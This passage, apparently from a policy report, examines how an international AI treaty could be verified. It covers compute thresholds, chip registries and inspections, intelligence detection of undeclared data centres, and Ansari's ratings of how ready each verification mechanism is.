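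At the speed used in the earlier examples, those 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, they could reach the same capability in 48 days after one year and in 8 days after two. A secret stock of chips that is too small to matter today could therefore become a serious concern while a treaty is still in force.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart therefore begin with the chips. The verifier would first locate a country's AI chips, then exclude sites that could not contribute to a large training run. The remaining sites would have to account for enough of their chip-hours that the rest would be too few for a violation. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 3.2 per cent of what a million chips provide in a quarter. In two years, the corresponding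 figure would be 0.09 per cent. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might train a model together, so few sites could safely be excluded.

Aarne and Petrie would register AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, and send inspectors to a random selection. A first census could use manufacturers' and governments' existing records. They expect it to cover most chips easily, because a small number of multinational companies own the vast majority. The records would be least reliable for the chips a treaty most needs to find, because smugglers would not record theirs accurately and China could instruct its own manufacturers to leave chips out. Aarne and Petrie accept that no census could prove that a government had no secret data centre. They hope to reduce the amount of unaccounted-for computing power to about what other marginal sources, such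 as gaming chips, provide.

Reports from the best-known AI developers would cover much less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. A national report would also have to include cloud companies, other businesses and the armed forces.

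A state might declare its chips honestly and later claim to have lost some. This is plausible only if chips regularly go missing, so Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Chips could also log when they were on, and inspectors could ask about any gaps. These measures disclose more than reporting only a total.

Intelligence agencies can look for what the registry has missed. They might study satellite images for unexplained buildings, investigate possible front companies, or notice that several leading researchers have stopped publishing. This requires no consent or new chip features. Aarne and Petrie cite the precedent of agencies helping nuclear inspectors find undeclared sites. One of their examples is Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 air strike on a suspected reactor in Syria.

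Commercial incentives might also discourage undeclared training runs. If observers could match every model on sale to a declared run, a company would gain little from training an expensive model in secret, because it could never sell it. This would not deter a government that wanted a model only for its own use.

### The readiness of treaty mechanisms

Ansari found in April 2026 that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative, and judged how well each would suit domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty or voluntary action by companies. Compute counters, guarantee processors and cryptographic proofs of training all suit a treaty well but still need research. A system requiring several governments to approve a training run before it begins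 was rated speculative.

The ratings come from Ansari's reading of policy and engineering publications from 2022 to 2026. Where sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari chose the lower rating. No expert panel reviewed the results, and secret work by governments or chipmakers may be further ahead. Experts disagree about hardware that rival states could use, with estimates given to the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

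Physical inspections and power monitoring are important exceptions to Ansari's finding, since both also suit a treaty well and can be deployed now, at least in a basic form. Chip registries should be ready soon. But most of the methods that are ready require a state to show a rival its buildings or tell it how many chips it has, and methods that would keep this information private still need years of work.

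Ansari also warns that governments can require new features in most advanced chips only while a few companies make them, and suggests that this leverage could disappear between about 2032 and 2036. That deadline matters most for features that one state wants to impose on another. China could still choose to put a counter in its own chips after 2036, but by then a treaty might have to cover chips from more manufacturers.

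Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace technology that is not ready. If a treaty became urgent in the next few years, a state that refused such access could offer little except totals that its rival could not check.
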